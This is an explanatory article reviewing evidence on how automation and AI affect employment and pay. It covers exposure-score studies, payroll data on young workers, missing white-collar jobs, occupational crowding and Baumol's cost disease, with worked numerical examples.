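In 2013, Frey and Osborne gave telemarketers a 99 per cent probability of computerisation and fashion models 98 per cent. In *Rethinking Automation Risk*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026) report that the number of American telemarketers fell by 51 per cent between 2019 and 2024, while the number of models rose by 131 per cent. Most follow-up studies test whether a ranking is right on average, which it can be even when it is this wrong about individual occupations.

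### The 2013 ranking and the offshoring forecast

Georgieff and Milanez (2021), in *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation*, followed 38 occupations in 21 countries from 2012 to 2019. They used later OECD estimates of risk, which put an average of 14 per cent of jobs at high risk. Consistent with the ranking, employment grew by 18 per cent in low-risk jobs and by 6 per cent in high-risk ones. However, countries with more high-risk jobs did not gain jobs more slowly than others. Workers with little schooling became more concentrated in high-risk occupations, but their employment rate stayed about the same relative to other groups, largely because there were fewer of them.

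Broady and colleagues tested the 2013 probabilities themselves on 70 occupations:

| Probability of computerisation | Occupations | Number that lost jobs | Average change in employment, 2019–24 | Average change in pay, 2019–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% or more | 36 | 21 | −3% | +26% |
| 30% to just under 70% | 18 | 11 | −6% | +21% |
| Under 30% | 16 | 8 | +8% | +22% |

These averages count every occupation equally, regardless of how many people work in it. With the occupation of models left out, employment in the high-risk group fell by about 6 per cent and its pay rose by about 23 per cent. The low-risk group therefore did better on jobs than the other two groups, though half its occupations shrank, and its pay rose no faster. American consumer prices also rose by about 23 per cent in those years, so no group's pay rose much faster than prices.

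The 70 occupations come from the two ends of a ranking based on how people use Microsoft's Copilot, so they are not a random sample and occupations in the middle are missing. The period also includes the pandemic, which emptied restaurants and hotels for reasons unrelated to automation.

Massenkoff and McCrory, the economists behind Anthropic's observed exposure score, cite an earlier estimate about offshoring as a warning. In 2009, the economist Alan Blinder estimated that roughly a quarter of American jobs could move abroad, but a decade later most of those jobs had kept growing at a healthy rate. Like an exposure score, Blinder's measure covered what firms could do, and many firms had no reason to move the jobs.

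The Bureau of Labor Statistics' projected job growth for 2024 to 2034 is 0.6 percentage points lower for every 10-point increase in observed exposure. Eloundou's labels alone show no such link. The two economists also caution that the bureau's earlier projections have usually had the direction right but added little to simply extending past trends, so this agreement is only weak support for their score.

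### Fifty years of robots

The evidence on robot exposure covers a longer period. According to Anthropic, employment and wages fell further in jobs more exposed to robots than in others over the past 50 years, a period in which robots became able to do more physical work.

A comparison like this also reflects anything else that happened to the same workers. People in exposed jobs are more likely to be male, less educated and lower paid, and many worked in industries that faced Chinese competition or moved their factories. Economists still dispute how many jobs were lost because of trade with China, and studies of industrial robots have reached opposing conclusions. The 50-year result is good evidence that exposed jobs did badly, but weaker evidence that robots caused it.

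The result is compatible with the finding that robots are cheaper than people for only 0.3 per cent of today's tasks. Once a robot has taken over a task, that task is no longer among those people do. The 0.3 per cent therefore covers only the remaining tasks, and is a poor measure of how much work robots have already taken.

*Technology and Labor Markets* (Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) measured exposure to new technology over almost two centuries and found that technological progress in the twentieth century consistently raised demand for better-paid occupations that required more education. Language models reach a different group, so the historical record is a poor guide to who will lose from software. Before ChatGPT's release, the quarter of American workers with the highest observed exposure earned 47 per cent more than workers with no exposure, and 17.4 per cent of them had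 graduate degrees, compared with 4.5 per cent of the latter.

### Software exposure since ChatGPT

Massenkoff and McCrory used the government's monthly household survey to compare unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers and the 30 per cent with no exposure. The gap has hardly changed since late 2022. Their method can detect a change of about one percentage point or more. They would have seen unemployment among exposed workers double from 3 to 6 per cent, as the national rate doubled in the 2007–2009 recession, but could easily have missed a rise from 3 to 3.5 per cent.

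Unemployment figures also miss many young people, because someone who has never worked has no previous occupation to report. So the two economists measured how many people aged 22 to 25 started new jobs each month. About 2 per cent started one in an unexposed occupation, the same as before. The share starting one in a highly exposed occupation fell by about half a percentage point. Averaged over the period since ChatGPT's release, that share was 14 per cent below its 2022 rate, a drop that was only just statistically significant. Workers over 25 showed no such drop. Some of the young people may have stayed in their old jobs, found work elsewhere or gone back to college.

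Payroll records give firmer evidence. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used data up to September 2025 from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in exposed occupations fell by 16 per cent relative to other occupations. For example, if a firm's unexposed young staff grew from 100 to 105, its exposed young staff would fall from 100 to about 88. Employment of experienced workers held steady. The losses were concentrated in occupations where AI automates work rather than helping with it.

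Brynjolfsson and colleagues' result held after they controlled for anything that affected each firm as a whole, such as a general hiring freeze, and when they left out technology companies and jobs that people can do from home. These checks rule out several other explanations, but not a change that affected the same occupations in every firm at once, such as a glut of computing graduates.

*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, studies new graduates, whom household surveys tend to lose track of. Among graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI, employment initially fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 per cent. Earnings fell partly because graduates moved into lower-paying sectors.

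Findings on pay are less consistent. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that firms adjusted mainly by employing fewer people, with little change in pay. The investment firm Apollo's *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (2026) reports slower growth in real wages in highly exposed jobs after 2023, but no detectable effect on employment. An earlier Danish study of 25,000 workers, described in The Decoder's *Anthropic's new study shows AI is nowhere near its theoretical job disruption*, found no measurable change in wages or hours, although many of the workers used AI.

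Studies of whole occupations can hide what happens to newcomers. Broady and colleagues found that employment rose by 4 per cent between 2019 and 2024 in the 38 occupations best suited to AI, as measured by Copilot use, and fell by about 1 per cent in the 35 least suited. But in 2024, employment in the best-suited group slipped from 8.66 million to 8.62 million, while the least-suited group grew by 2.4 per cent. The data end before AI agents were in wide use.

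### The missing white-collar jobs

The largest recent estimate comes from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that the two organisations extended the 2005 to 2019 growth in white-collar employment to the present. On that path, the United States would have about 33.4 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million more than the roughly 31.9 million it has. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say the shortfall comes from firms not hiring workers rather than laying them off.

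The 1.5 million gap depends on the assumed trend. It disappears if white-collar employment would have grown about 0.7 percentage points a year more slowly after 2019 even without AI. The researchers suggest that higher interest rates and the unwinding of heavy pandemic hiring may explain part of the gap.

The timing also suggests that the job losses had other causes, at least at first. According to the Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026), finance, information and professional services have been losing jobs since late 2022. ChatGPT was released only in November of that year, so firms had not had time to reorganise around it when the losses began.

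Job advertisements fit the AI explanation better. In industries that use AI widely, the share of advertisements for entry-level jobs was 3 to 8 per cent below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026. Across the wider economy, the share hardly changed. Interest rates would have to affect beginners in those industries especially strongly to produce the same pattern. Together with the payroll and graduate studies, this makes it likely that AI has reduced hiring of young people in exposed occupations. None of these studies shows how many of the 1.5 million jobs are missing because of AI.

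### Why a resistant occupation may still be a poor bet

Pay in an occupation can fall even if none of its tasks are automated, because people who cannot find work elsewhere may move into it. Suppose 1,000 people work as home carers for $20 an hour, and 100 former office workers join them. If employers hire only 0.5 per cent more carers for each 1 per cent fall in pay, the wage has to drop to about $16.50 for all 1,100 to have jobs. If employers hire 2 per cent more, the wage has to drop only to about $19.10.

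Workers leaving declining occupations could add a large share to the workforce of a small one. In *Workforce in motion*, a report from the consultancy McKinsey, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) expect the economy to create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces. They still estimate that about 11 million Americans (range 6 to 16 million) in declining occupations may need to change occupation. If 1 per cent of the 11 million became hairdressers, the number of hairdressers would rise by 18 per cent.

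Credential requirements will limit which jobs displaced workers can crowd into. Ramírez and colleagues estimate that roughly 85 per cent of growing jobs require a certificate or other credential, and that only about one in seven displaced workers could move into a growing job with little or no retraining. Nurses and electricians are therefore better protected from crowding than cleaners and waiters, whose jobs people can enter within days. The census finding that graduates moved to lower-paying sectors suggests that the first step of crowding, people taking lower-paid jobs, has begun. A resulting fall in pay for the workers already in those jobs would be harder to detect.

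Automation can also reduce demand for services by lowering customers' incomes. Workers exposed to software earn more than average, so they are good customers for restaurants, salons and private tutors. Suppose the households around a restaurant lose 10 per cent of their income. If spending on restaurant meals has an income elasticity of 1.5, it falls by about 15 per cent, while spending on groceries, with an elasticity of 0.5, falls by about 5 per cent. Imas's forecast for human services relies on their high income elasticity, which would also make them lose more than other businesses if incomes fell.

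It is unclear whether incomes will fall. The economists' models that Anthropic cites range from modest growth to a 2024 scenario by Korinek and Suh in which output doubles and wages collapse. In that scenario the money goes to the owners of machines, who would have to spend much more on services such as haircuts and restaurant meals to replace the spending of millions of customers. Governments could make up some of the lost demand. Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents, wants to use revenue from AI-driven productivity to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services.

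Employers can also redesign work so that lower-paid workers can do it. For example, a ward might have ten nurses paid $45 an hour, who spend half their time assessing patients and half on physical care. If software takes over most of the assessment, the hospital could keep three nurses to check it and hire seven assistants at $20 an hour for the rest. The ward would still have ten staff, but its hourly wage bill would fall from $450 to $275 and seven nursing jobs would be gone. Exposure scores would correctly rate the physical care as resistant to automation, but they would not predict that loss.

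Wilmers and colleagues found that Anthropic has been hiring a smaller share of junior technical staff, and that its hiring managers now put more weight on autonomy and judgement relative to technical expertise. In office work, the people who qualify for a job may change even if its title doesn't.

### Baumol's cost disease

Pay can also rise in an occupation whose workers produce no more than before. The economist William Baumol described this effect, now called Baumol's cost disease, in the 1960s, using the example of a string quartet. Performing a quartet takes four players and as much time as it did two centuries ago, but musicians' pay has risen because people who could earn more elsewhere would otherwise stop playing for a living.

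Suppose a factory worker and a hairdresser both earn $20 an hour. The factory worker makes ten units an hour and the hairdresser gives two haircuts, so labour costs $2 a unit and $10 a haircut. New machinery doubles the factory worker's output to 20 units and pay there rises to $40, so a unit still costs $2 in labour. The salon now has to pay about $40 as well, or its staff will leave for the factory, so a haircut costs $20 in labour. The hairdresser still gives two haircuts an hour but earns twice as much, and clients whose own pay has doubled can afford the higher price.

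This works only if the factory raises wages as it becomes more productive and still wants more workers. If it replaces workers with machines, the salon has no rival employer's wages to match, and the former factory workers apply for salon jobs. The same productivity gain can therefore raise or lower hairdressers' pay, depending on whether the exposed sector is hiring. The fall in white-collar employment since 2023 makes a rise look less likely.

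Recent pay figures support it slightly. Broady and colleagues found that average pay rose by 25 per cent between 2019 and 2024 in the occupations least suited to AI and by about 22 per cent in those best suited. Pay for dishwashers, housekeeping cleaners and massage therapists rose by 34 to 36 per cent. But the number of people in these jobs fell by 8 to 10 per cent, and employers may have struggled to fill unpleasant or badly paid jobs after the pandemic. Broady and colleagues mention labour shortages and inflation as possible reasons for the rise in the least-suited group.

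Higher pay also makes machines more attractive. A robot that could cut hair for $14 would not save a salon money if labour cost $10 a haircut, but it would if labour cost $20. The cost disease can raise a hairdresser's pay for as long as no machine can do the work or clients insist on a person. Once a machine can do the work and clients accept it, the higher pay gives the salon a reason to replace the hairdresser.
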